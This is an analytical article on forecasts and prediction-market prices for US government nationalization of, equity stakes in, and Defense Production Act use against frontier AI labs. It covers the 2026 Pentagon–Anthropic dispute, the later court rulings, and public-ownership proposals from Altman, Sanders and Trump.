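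A milder form of control got lower odds. In the second half of 2025, the 72 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. The deadline is a year earlier than the control question's, which explains some of the difference. The government can also take control of one troubled company without having a general power to block releases. These forecasts predate the restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, which showed that officials can stop a release, at least for a while, without a formal licensing system.

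The control and veto questions both opened on 11 June 2025. A day later, ChristianWilliams (2025) announced in *Forecast AI 2027* a Metaculus series based on the "AI 2027" scenario, in which AI agents begin automating AI research in 2027 and set off an arms race between the United States and China. The two questions probably belong to that series. If so, many of the forecasters presumably took the scenario seriously, but they still thought a takeover unlikely.

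Metaculus also has a question on which named AI companies the government will nationalize before 2030. Only three people had forecast on it by June 2026, according to a Metaculus listing, compared with about 1,900 on the question of when the first general AI system will arrive.

### Manifold

The highest recent price on outright nationalization is 65%, in a market on whether the government will nationalize a top US lab by the end of 2030. The market had reached that price by 19 June 2026, with 39 traders, according to *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* on CoinRithm, a site that republishes prediction-market prices. It was at 42% in early 2025, according to a Manifold list of related questions.

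The table gives the latest figure for each of the main Manifold markets.

| Market | Deadline | Odds of YES | Traders | Date, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRithm: US nationalizes a top lab | End of 2030 | 65% | 39 | June 2026 |
| Manifold: US takes ownership or control of a major lab | End of 2028 | 23% | 9 | September 2025 |
| Manifold: hard nationalization of any frontier firm (Young) | 1 January 2030 | 47% | 9 | September 2025 |
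| Manifold: soft nationalization of any frontier firm (Young) | 1 January 2030 | 79% | 12 | June 2026 |
| Manifold: control of OpenAI or its technologies | End of 2029 | 21% | 88 | February 2026 |
| Manifold: control of Anthropic or its technologies | End of 2029 | 22% | 7 | September 2024 |
| Manifold: functional control of Anthropic | End of 2027 | 14% | 4 | April 2026 |
| Manifold: AGI project on Aschenbrenner's terms | End of 2028 | 35% | 42 | January 2025 |
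| Manifold: American or Chinese $10 billion AI project (Carlini) | "By 2030" | 77% | 7 | April 2026 |

The OpenAI market deserves the most attention because it has the most traders. Its price fell from 37% in November 2024, when it had 67 traders, to 21% as more people joined. The Anthropic market, which has the same rules, was at 22% in September 2024, when almost nobody had traded on it. The 21% and 22% prices are more than a year apart, so their similarity doesn't show that traders see the two companies as equally exposed.

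The 35% on Aschenbrenner's terms is hard to take at face value, because the project would have to spend a trillion dollars on computing. Some traders may have bet on the market's title rather than its rules, or expected it to be resolved generously. The price had been 40% a little earlier, by December 2024, when the Manifold market had 38 traders.

The prices in Carlini's market were 8% by 2026, 42% by 2027, 59% by 2028, 70% by 2029 and 77% by 2030. They are less precise than they look, because total trading came to only 221 mana, less than a quarter of what Manifold gives each new user for free. The prices and trading total in April 2026 were identical to those on a Manifold copy from December 2025, so the April prices don't reflect anything that happened in between.

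Traders seem to have read "by 2026" as "before 2026 begins", because that answer fell from 34% on a Manifold copy from July 2025 to 8% near the end of the year, while the later years hardly moved. On this reading, "by 2027" expires at the end of December 2026. If no qualifying project exists by then, the 42% on that answer will fall to zero. Even if traders' views about governments don't change, the 77% chance of a project by 2030 would then fall 17 points, to (77 − 42) / (100 − 42), or about 60%.

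Some prices in two smaller markets mean little. In a Manifold market on the year in which the first US lab will be nationalized, three traders put the probability at 10% by 2025, rising to 31% by 2030. Every answer after that, including "later or never", was at exactly 50%, which was probably the starting price. A Manifold list from January 2025 had the United States or Britain nationalizing any frontier lab by 2035 at 44%. That was only two percentage points above the list's 42% for a top US lab by 2030, although it covered a second country, a wider choice of labs and five more years.

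### Why 12% and 42% need not conflict

Around the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a nationalized organization would build the first AGI at 12%, while Manifold traders put the chance that a top US lab would be nationalized by the end of 2030 at 42%. The Metaculus question depends only on who owns the first organization to build AGI when it does so, whereas the Manifold question resolves yes if any top US lab is nationalized before the deadline.

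Here is one way for a single person to believe both numbers. The 42% is made up of three parts:

- 12 points for a private lab reaching AGI and the government stepping in afterwards
- 20 points for the government taking over one or more labs, only for a lab it left alone to get there first
- 10 points for the government taking over the eventual winner before it wins

Only the last part counts on Metaculus. Adding 2 percentage points for winners that are nationalized after 2030 or in another country brings the total to 12%.

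The 20 points are plausible if the government takes only some of the labs, since it would have to guess which one will develop AGI first. In October 2025, 58 forecasters on a question listed beside Anthony's gave Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, a 32.7% chance of being first, ahead of OpenAI at 23.2% and Anthropic at 18%. At those odds, a government that picked Alphabet would be wrong about two times out of three. Yet traders on Young's market gave Google DeepMind the lowest odds of hard nationalization among the named firms.

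However the 42% is divided, at most 12 points can go to cases where a nationalized lab builds the first AGI, so at least 30 must go to cases where it doesn't. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of the leading labs shortly before superintelligence. In most cases where a takeover happens, the lab that builds AGI first would then be part of a government project. Someone with his views could not easily accept the split and would think either that 12% is too low or that 42% is too high.

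The gap has also grown. The probability is now 65% that a top lab is nationalized and 11% that a government project builds the first AGI. If a nationalized lab counts as a government project, these forecasts are consistent only if at least 54 of the 65 points, or more than four-fifths, come from takeovers that happen after the first AGI is built or involve a lab that doesn't build it. A person could believe that, but it is more likely that the 39 traders and the 97 forecasters disagree.

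### Checking the odds on Young's market

Young's market is the only one with separate prices for several firms and for "any" firm, so we can estimate how far traders expect the takeovers to happen together. These Manifold prices are from June 2025, by which time eight people had traded. The last column divides each firm's hard price by the 47% for any firm, which gives the chance that the government takes over that firm if it takes over any.

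| Firm | Soft | Hard | Hard, if any firm is taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49% | 21% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 53% |
| Google DeepMind | 39% | 19% | 40% |
| xAI | 56% | 31% | 66% |
| Any other frontier firm | 64% | 39% | 83% |
| Any frontier firm at all | 78% | 47% | |

If the five risks are independent, the chance of no hard nationalization is 0.79 × 0.75 × 0.81 × 0.69 × 0.61, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one is about 80%. If the risks overlap completely, so that a firm is taken over only if every firm with a higher risk is too, the chance of at least one is the highest individual figure, 39%.

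The market price was 47%, much closer to 39% than to 80%. Traders' prices therefore imply that the government would most likely take over several of the firms together or none. The individual figures add up to 1.35 expected takeovers, counting "any other" as one firm. Dividing by 0.47 gives an average of 2.9 takeovers if the government takes over any of the five, compared with 1.7 if the risks were independent.

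The numbers almost exactly fit a simple model with a 47% chance that something, such as a war scare or an AI system that frightens officials, pushes Washington into taking over AI companies. If that happens, each firm has roughly the chance of being nationalized shown in the last column, independently of the others. Otherwise, no firm is nationalized.

The prices for soft nationalization imply less overlap between firms' risks than the prices for hard nationalization do. The chance of soft nationalization for at least one firm would be 98% if the risks were independent and 64% if they overlapped completely, and the market price was 78%. The lower overlap is reasonable because a firm can meet Young's soft conditions through its own contracts and deals, whereas hard nationalization probably needs a national decision.

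None of these prices contradict each other. Traders normally keep related prices in line, provided that someone is paying attention, because they can make a free profit when prices conflict. For example, if "any firm" had been at 35% while "any other firm" was at 39%, a trader could have bought YES on "any firm" for 35 and NO on "any other firm" for 61, spending 96 to receive at least 100 whatever happened. Every soft price is also above the matching hard one, as it should be, because hard nationalization counts as soft under Young's rules.

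But consistent prices can still be wrong, and eight people are too few to rely on. The strangest number is the 39% for a firm outside the four big names, twice the figure for Google DeepMind. That category covers many companies, which raises its odds, but a government worried about superintelligence would presumably start with the leaders. The figure was also 39% in January 2025, when Manifold showed seven traders, and in September 2025, when it showed nine. Total trading rose by only about 700 mana between those dates. The clustering may well reflect the opinion of one or two people who placed large early bets.

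### Where the two sites disagree

Autumn 2025 is the best point for comparing the forecasts, because three similar questions have figures from around then. Traders on Young's Manifold market gave a 47% chance of hard nationalization of any frontier firm by the start of 2030. On another Manifold market, nine traders gave a 23% chance that the government would take ownership or control of a major lab by the end of 2028. On Metaculus, 82 people gave a 20% chance of government control of any US AI company or project by the end of 2028.

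The extra year can't easily explain the jump from 23% to 47%. For it to do so, the chance of the government taking over a lab would have to rise from about 8% a year through 2028 to 31% (24/77) in 2029, assuming no takeover before then. Some people do expect 2029 to be far more dangerous than 2027, but Young's definition of a takeover is also stricter, which should lower his market's odds. The figure near 20% is more credible because two separate groups arrived at it, one of them ten times the size of Young's.

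By June 2026 the sites were further apart. Metaculus was at 23% for government control of an AI company by the end of 2028, and Manifold was at 65% for nationalization of a top lab by the end of 2030. Kalshi's nearly identical version of the Metaculus question, with a deadline at the end of 2029, was at 40% that month, according to Octagon AI. The three numbers don't track the probability of one event over time, because control of any AI company, however small, is enough for the Metaculus and Kalshi questions, while Manifold's requires the nationalization of a leading lab. A forecaster who accepted both the 23% and the 65% would need to think that, if the government had not taken control of any AI company by the end of 2028, it was more likely than not to nationalize one of the country's top AI companies in the next two years.

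## Real-money markets on government control and public stakes

Kalshi's contract on government control of any AI company or project before 2030 was at 37 cents on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap, and at 40 cents by early June. Both prices are well above the odds on the similar Metaculus question.

Very little money is at risk in this market, which weakens traders' incentive to think carefully. Octagon AI counted 419 contracts traded in total, which would pay out $419 at $1 each. The price stayed between 34% and 43% that spring. It fell nine points on 16 April and rose nine points two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move. Each move could have come from a single modest order.

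YES cost 40 cents and NO cost 62 cents, so buying one of each cost $1.02 for a guaranteed $1. An offer to sell NO at 62 cents is equivalent to an offer to buy YES at 38 cents. The highest bid for YES was therefore 38 cents and the lowest asking price was 40 cents, which put the implied probability between 38% and 40%.

Octagon AI's own model also gives an estimate of 40%. The match adds little evidence, because the accompanying commentary still refers to a "potential future Trump administration" more than a year after Trump returned to office. The commentary is more useful on the legal routes to control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, can force an investor to sell, and its conditions can include a government-approved trustee or conservator to oversee the company. If a conservator ran a lab, that would be a good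 argument for resolving Kalshi's market to YES, even if the government never bought a share. But the committee can act only if there is a foreign investment to review. Microsoft's published agreement with OpenAI also has no clause that lets the government step in during an emergency.

### SpaceX

SpaceX has owned the frontier lab xAI since February 2026, so a bet on the nationalization of SpaceX is now partly a bet on an AI company. The Motley Fool's *Will Trump Nationalize SpaceX?* reports that the odds of nationalization by January 2027 were about 11% in August 2025 and roughly 4% in mid-2026. It warns that few people were trading.

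The approaching deadline can explain nearly all of the fall from 11% to 4%. In August 2025 the contract had about sixteen and a half months to run, and an 11% chance over that period is about 0.7% a month. With five months left, the same monthly chance gives 3.5%, close to the 4% market price. Traders apparently thought the monthly risk was about the same as a year earlier, even though SpaceX had acquired an AI lab and gone public in the meantime.

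The SpaceX prices imply a risk of 8% or 9% a year. Kalshi's 40% for control of any AI company implies 13% a year if the risk is spread evenly over about 43 months. One company seems unlikely to account for more than half of the whole industry's risk. The SpaceX price is probably too high, because few people will tie up 96 cents for months to earn four cents by betting against it.

### What counts as a stake

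Markets on public stakes have a much lower threshold than government control. The Polymarket rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?*, require the federal government to acquire shares, voting rights or something equivalent in a named company by 31 December 2026. Stakes held through a body that the federal government fully owns or controls, such as a sovereign wealth fund, count, but purchases by states, pension funds, index funds or private individuals don't. An official announcement of a binding agreement by the deadline is enough, even if the deal isn't complete. Plans or suggestions alone don't count.

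Polymarket sets no minimum size for the government's stake, so a single non-voting share would count. In August 2026, Kalshi traders were betting on a slightly stricter condition, a 1% stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion after a funding round that closed by March, so a 1% stake would be worth about $8.5 billion.

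The Polymarket contract's rules exclude some arrangements that the public might well call a government stake. The contract would resolve NO if OpenAI gave shares directly to every citizen, because private individuals would own them. It would also resolve NO if the company signed an agreement to pay the Treasury a tenth of its profits, because a share of profits is not equity.

Until June, traders thought a government stake in a frontier lab unlikely. In April and May the price for OpenAI was around 13% to 15%. On 18 May it was 13 cents, with no trades in the previous 24 hours, according to Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?*. The odds for Anthropic fell from 26% to 16% over three days in mid-May. Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027* (2026) reported the fall with some surprise, because Anthropic had signed a partnership with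 the Department of Energy, promised $50 billion of data centres and given the government its models to test before release. None of those steps involves shares, and officials may even have less reason to want a stake in a lab that already cooperates this closely.

### Three proposals in June 2026

In the first week of June, Sam Altman, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump all turned out to favour public ownership, though in quite different forms.

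Altman's idea was the oldest. He first pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and raised it again with senior officials in the weeks before Fortune's report. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* made the discussions public on 4 June, citing three unnamed sources. The talks centred on companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends. Two days later, Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) noted that the parties had not settled the details.

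Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. He argues that the companies trained their models on humanity's writing, art and code, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own part of the result. The shares would carry votes, and the government would have as many board seats as the other owners, which would let it block decisions it considered harmful. Sanders also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals for public wealth funds of some kind.

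Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Newsday reported that the tax would apply to any company with $200 million in annual AI sales, including those that reach that level later.

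If a $7 trillion fund owns half of the companies, they must be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is about 6% of that, so most of the value would have to come from much larger companies that do many things besides AI. The bill would make such companies split off their AI businesses so that the public could own half of those. If the fund paid out 5% a year, it would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The senator's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the fund and its dividends would still shrink if share prices fell.

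Trump endorsed the general idea on Friday 5 June, telling reporters that a partnership with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. He hoped that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success. Lichtenberg connects this to growing hostility to AI companies among Trump's own supporters. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to an eye for profit, and reports that he joked, when speaking of the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, that he would make a good stockbroker. Trump gave no percentage and didn't mention votes or board seats. He was still exploring investments on 22 June, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

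Altman soon met the senator and agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not with 50%, according to the LPE Project, which publishes left-leaning legal scholarship. By 2 July Altman's version had become the 5% stake in each leading company. Moon reports that the stakes would go to US sovereign funds.

The three proposals would have different effects on the markets, even if each became reality before the relevant deadline.

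| Proposal | Polymarket: stake in the company | Kalshi: operational control | Young's soft nationalization checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: 5% of each leading company | Yes | No | Probably no |
| Bernie Sanders: 50%, with votes and board seats | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Trump: an unspecified "partnership" | Yes if a federal body holds shares; no if citizens hold them or the deal only shares profits | No | Probably no |

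The senator's plan satisfies two categories of Nathan Young's Manifold checklist, because the government would hold more than a quarter of the votes and more than one board seat. It falls just short of majority ownership, because the government would hold exactly half of the shares. On Kalshi, the answer would depend on whether the power to block decisions counts as operational control when the company's own executives still run it day to day.

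### From 18% to 64% and back

Prediction Hunt reported that the odds of a US stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18% to 64% in three days. It argued that the higher price made sense because the White House wanted a deal, OpenAI was inviting one, and support from the left made opposition in Congress less likely. The article also gave good reasons for doubt: a stake might need approval from Congress, the two sides would have to agree on terms, and OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, might object to a new shareholder who paid nothing. If OpenAI issued enough free shares to give the government 5%, an investor with 10% of the company would end up with 9.5%, a loss of about $4.3 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

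The article also says that the government must hold the shares by 31 December, but Polymarket's rule requires only a binding agreement by then. YES is therefore somewhat more likely than the article implies. Lawyers would still have less than seven months to draft a kind of agreement that no American AI company had signed before.

A forecaster could divide the problem into three steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Trump and Altman both stay interested, a 60% chance that they and the investors then agree on terms, and a 50% chance that they sign in time. The overall probability is then 24%. Reaching 64% would require a chance of about 86% at each step. Statements by three prominent people are good evidence for the first step but much weaker evidence for the other two.

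By 17 June the price was back to 20%. At a constant daily risk, the passage of eleven days would have lowered the odds only from 64% to about 62%. Either traders learned something discouraging or, more likely, the people who bought during the excitement had overpaid and other traders corrected the price. The price had fallen before the senator introduced the bill.

Altman's 5% proposal in July was much more specific than anything Trump had said in June. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as at an early stage. If traders had thought the proposal important, the price of the OpenAI contract should have risen. Instead, it fell from 20% a month earlier to 16% by 14 July, according to Accrue, close to the 17% or 18% expected from the shorter time remaining alone. However, only about $1,000 had ever been traded on the contract, so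 it may be that nobody with an opinion about the proposal had traded.

That Polymarket listing covers 18 companies. The quantum computing companies D-Wave and Rigetti are both above 90%, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries is at 64%, and the other 15 average 22%. OpenAI at 16% and Anthropic at 20% are both below that average, and below the drug company Eli Lilly at 27%. It would be strange if the government were more likely to buy into Eli Lilly than into a lab whose chief executive was offering it shares, but the Eli Lilly price is probably meaningless because it rests on only $198 of trading.

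The companies at the top of the list resemble those the government has already invested in. It owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, and Axios reports that it often got them in return for federal money that was originally meant to come without an ownership stake. Officials can easily add a condition to a grant that a company is waiting for. They have less leverage over OpenAI, because it raised $122 billion from private investors in its last round. Washington would have to offer something other than cash, or OpenAI would have to want a federal shareholder for its own reasons.

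### Objections from the right and the left

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every version of public ownership. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalization. His definition of soft nationalization is broader than Cheng and Katzke's and includes a 5% gift, although Altman's proposal would probably not meet Young's checklist.

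Thierer mainly argues that markets discover by trial and error which products, firms and business models work. A government that part-owned AI systems would have to decide for itself which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer would deal with concerns about AI through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

This is a strong objection to the senator's plan, under which a single commission would vote half the shares of competing companies. If OpenAI wanted to cut its prices to take customers from Anthropic, the commission would have a stake in both companies. The objection is weaker against a small non-voting stake, because officials would not make decisions about products. But they would still have to decide which companies count as "leading", and the public fund would then profit when those companies beat newcomers.

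Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier make a similar point from the left in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They share the senator's aims but expect public ownership to give companies more influence over the government. A government that owns AI shares gains when their price rises, so it has a reason to remove regulations, hold back competitors and tolerate the exploitation of workers. Their example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, those stakes haven't made the companies greener, and the government's dependence on the companies has held back its climate policy.

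They suspect that AI executives like the idea because the executives expect each dollar of shares they give up to bring back more than a dollar in favourable policy. If so, this is the motive missing from the bargain above, and it should raise the odds of a small voluntary stake. It doesn't raise the odds of the senator's plan, since no favour is likely to be worth half of a company.

As alternatives to public shareholdings, Sanders and Schneier propose taxing data centres' energy use and having public institutions build AI models that private companies must match or beat. They point to Apertus, a language model built by Swiss universities and public servants, and acknowledge that it performs well below the best commercial models. Its developers, however, disclose more about how they built it.

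Eleven weeks later the same two authors proposed outright nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. By then Nvidia's share price was slumping, SpaceX's had dropped soon after its listing, and people doubted whether the labs would ever make a lasting profit. The paper gives three reasons why the labs might not. Frontier models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. The best models perform much alike, which keeps prices down. And Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

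The article argues that if the two labs fail, the government should take them over and divide each in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centres would run like electricity or water utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries or leave.

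The two articles are compatible, though they seem to conflict. In June the authors objected to the government becoming a shareholder that profits when AI companies do. That objection doesn't apply to a public agency, which has no share price to protect. Their August proposal is close to the publicly built models they wanted in June, except that the government would take over failed companies instead of starting from nothing.

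Kalshi's control contract would clearly pay out if the government ran the labs as public agencies. But a contract on equity stakes might not pay out if the government bought the labs' models and data centres from a bankruptcy court without acquiring shares.

The salary proposal shows how hard this would be to carry out. Nationalization can transfer data centres and models, but researchers can resign. A rival paying market salaries could hire many of them within weeks, and the government would own a lab without the people who made it valuable. The plan makes the most sense if the whole industry has collapsed, leaving few such rivals.

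### The odds after 2026

In August 2026 Kalshi listed contracts with successive deadlines on a 1% government stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The last deadline is 20 January 2029, the end of Trump's term.

| Deadline | Price | Chance in the period since the previous deadline, if it hasn't happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| Before 2028 | 35% | 19 ÷ 84 = 23% |
| Before 20 January 2029 | 48% | 13 ÷ 65 = 20% |

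In the second row, 84 is the percent chance of no deal by the end of 2026, and 19 is the part of that 84 in which a deal follows in 2027. The third row works the same way, starting from the 65% chance of no deal by the end of 2027.

The 16% chance for the first period covers only four or five months. That corresponds to about 35% or 40% a year, well above the 23% for 2027. Traders seem to have thought that the talks of that summer would either produce a deal soon or lose momentum. That is a reasonable view of a negotiation that depends heavily on one president and one chief executive.

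Kalshi's 16% for 2026 also looks high beside Polymarket's July prices, which gave a 16% chance of a stake in OpenAI and a 20% chance of one in Anthropic. The chance of a stake in both can't be higher than the lower of those two figures, and it would be only about 3% if the deals were independent. Kalshi's 16% fits those prices only if every deal with OpenAI also includes Anthropic. Altman's proposal covers all the leading companies, so a large overlap makes sense, but a complete one is unlikely. If one company were willing and the other reluctant, the government would probably sign with the willing one first.

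OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June to sell shares to the public, which could affect the prediction markets with later deadlines. Once a company is listed, a federal fund can buy 1% of it on the stock market without negotiating with its board. For OpenAI, that would cost about $8.5 billion at the March valuation. But a gift of shares might become harder, because the company would have to justify the cost to thousands of new shareholders.

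The talks that became public in June had produced proposals by late summer, but no announced agreement. On 23 August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders still described a federal share in the labs as something that "some observers have proposed". In early December 2026, this year's contracts have less than four weeks left. With no news since mid-August, the shorter time alone would cut the 16% to about 3%. If the year ends without a deal, the August prices imply a 23% chance of a stake in both companies by the end of 2027 and 38% by the end of Trump's term.

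## Forecasts of Defense Production Act use against AI companies

The government can also try to command a lab without owning any of it, most likely under the Defense Production Act (DPA). In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act on Anthropic, and traders gave this about a 23% chance of happening. Hegseth chose a different punishment, and by April the odds had fallen to 7%.

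### Five ways to use the act

The act's powers vary widely in how much they let the government require of a company. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I, the part of the act that allows compulsion. One, the priority order, only puts the government ahead of other customers for the same product, and agencies use it routinely, including for software.

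The other Title I power goes much further. The president can make a company accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during COVID, but has barely used allocation otherwise.

| Power | What it would mean for a frontier lab | Example |
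|---|---|---|
| Information demands (Title VII) | It reports on its training runs and safety tests | Biden's order on AI developers, October 2023 |
| Priority orders (Title I) | It serves the government before other customers | Routine defence purchasing |
| Compelled contracts and allocation (Title I) | It accepts work it would refuse, or the government decides who gets its services | Medical supplies during COVID |
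| Funding (Title III) | It receives grants, loans or guaranteed prices | Refineries, October 2026 |
| Voluntary agreements | It coordinates with rivals without breaking competition law | Munitions suppliers, June 2026 |

Any of these would count as "using the DPA on AI". On the loosest reading, the government did so years ago. Biden's order relied on Title VII of the act, and *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the companies were about to start submitting their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Republicans had called even those reporting rules overreach, so it was surprising when a Republican administration threatened something far more coercive a year later.

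### The ultimatum

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, signed in the summer of 2025, barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic wouldn't drop its two limits.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday 24 February. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, they might invoke the DPA or declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. A defence official told the Washington Post that the DPA would let the Pentagon use Anthropic "regardless of if they want to or not".

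The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and gone to a competitor. But Claude was then the only frontier model working on its classified networks, and another official admitted that "we need them and we need them now". Compulsion makes most sense in this situation, where the government can't easily buy the same thing elsewhere, and becomes less attractive as more labs become able to do classified work.

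### What the Pentagon could lawfully demand

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the answer depends on what exactly the government orders.

The government might want the existing Claude without the two contractual limits. It would argue that this is the same product on different terms. Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. The regulations favour Anthropic by default, because a company may refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. However, the Commerce Department can override that default, and the government could also use its allocation power, which lets it set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that power arguably favours the government here, though neither side is certain to win.

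The Pentagon might instead order Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act doesn't clearly allow the government to demand products a company doesn't normally make. The Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, partly because it was sceptical of vast powers based on vague laws. An order to retrain might also violate the First Amendment, if a company's choices about how to train its model count as speech. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases a judge refused the FBI's request, but the law the FBI relied on gave it a weaker basis than the DPA would.

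These doubts matter less for forecasting because they mainly concern whether an order would survive in court, while most DPA questions are about whether the government issues one. Refusing to comply is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest and ask a judge to block the order within days. A question about invocation could resolve YES before the judge had ruled.

A threat to use the DPA can also work without an order. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. If a lab gives in because it fears the DPA, the market resolves NO even though the government got what it wanted.

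Close observers of the dispute disagreed about how bad a DPA order would be. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, thought it could be anything from a mostly harmless gesture to de facto nationalization. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official quoted there, expected the severe version, with Pentagon staff inside Anthropic helping decide on training and safeguards. Ball called this the "quasi-nationalization" of a frontier lab, and thezvi predicted that large numbers of technical staff would quit if quasi-nationalization succeeded. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that DPA use would be less bad for the company than the supply chain label.

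They may both be right, because they have different orders in mind. An order that only changed the contract would leave Anthropic's executives in charge. The kind of order Ball feared could cause Kalshi's market on government control, then at 37%, to resolve to YES.

### The designation and the courts

Anthropic refused, and on Friday 27 February Hegseth announced that it was a supply chain risk. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, observed that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by then. The two threats had always contradicted each other, because the DPA threat implied that the military couldn't do without Claude, while the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep, although Hegseth gave the military six months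 to stop using it.

Endrias and Rozenshtein describe the Pentagon's approach as close to the beginning of a "partial nationalization of the AI industry", in which the government seizes the technology and, if it can't, destroys the company. That fairly describes the threats, but the designation itself gave the government less control over Anthropic than it had as a customer. If the government gained any control, it came from the warning to other labs.

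The harm the designation could do to Anthropic depended on its scope. Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors and supply Anthropic's computing power, so under his interpretation the company might have been unable to operate. Anthropic said the designation affected only the use of Claude on defence contracts, and Endrias and Rozenshtein agreed that the law covered only the government's own purchasing.

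Anthropic's formal designation as a "supply chain risk" followed on 5 March, according to Accrue's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* (2026). Anthropic sued a few days later, and a California court soon issued a preliminary injunction. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the court had determined that the Pentagon's punitive measures were unlawful. On 28 August, a California judge ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

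But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a separate rule, which the company challenged in Washington. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national security tasks.

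On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic also says in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

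If the ruling stands, it should slightly lower the odds of DPA use in disputes like this one. A defence secretary who wants to punish a lab can exclude it, which has now held up in court, instead of trying a power that courts have hardly tested. But exclusion doesn't help a government that needs the lab's model, so the ruling barely changes the odds in that case.

### The odds on Anthropic

Between the ultimatum and the deadline, traders in the markets that thezvi cited gave DPA use a 23% chance, the designation 16% and Anthropic's surrender 14%. The designation happened, which is weak evidence against the traders, since events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six.

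The table also includes two broader questions about the DPA.

| Question | Deadline | Odds of YES | Traders | Date, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: OpenAI nationalized or subject to the DPA | Mid-2030 | 32% | Not shown | January 2025 |
| Manifold: DPA used to compel Anthropic | 1 July 2026 | 13% | 68 | March 2026 |
| Manifold: Pentagon invokes the DPA (market on the Anthropic feud) | 1 July 2026 | 7% | 588 | April 2026 |
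| Manifold: any DPA invocation in 2026 | End of 2026 | 23% | 6 | April 2026 |

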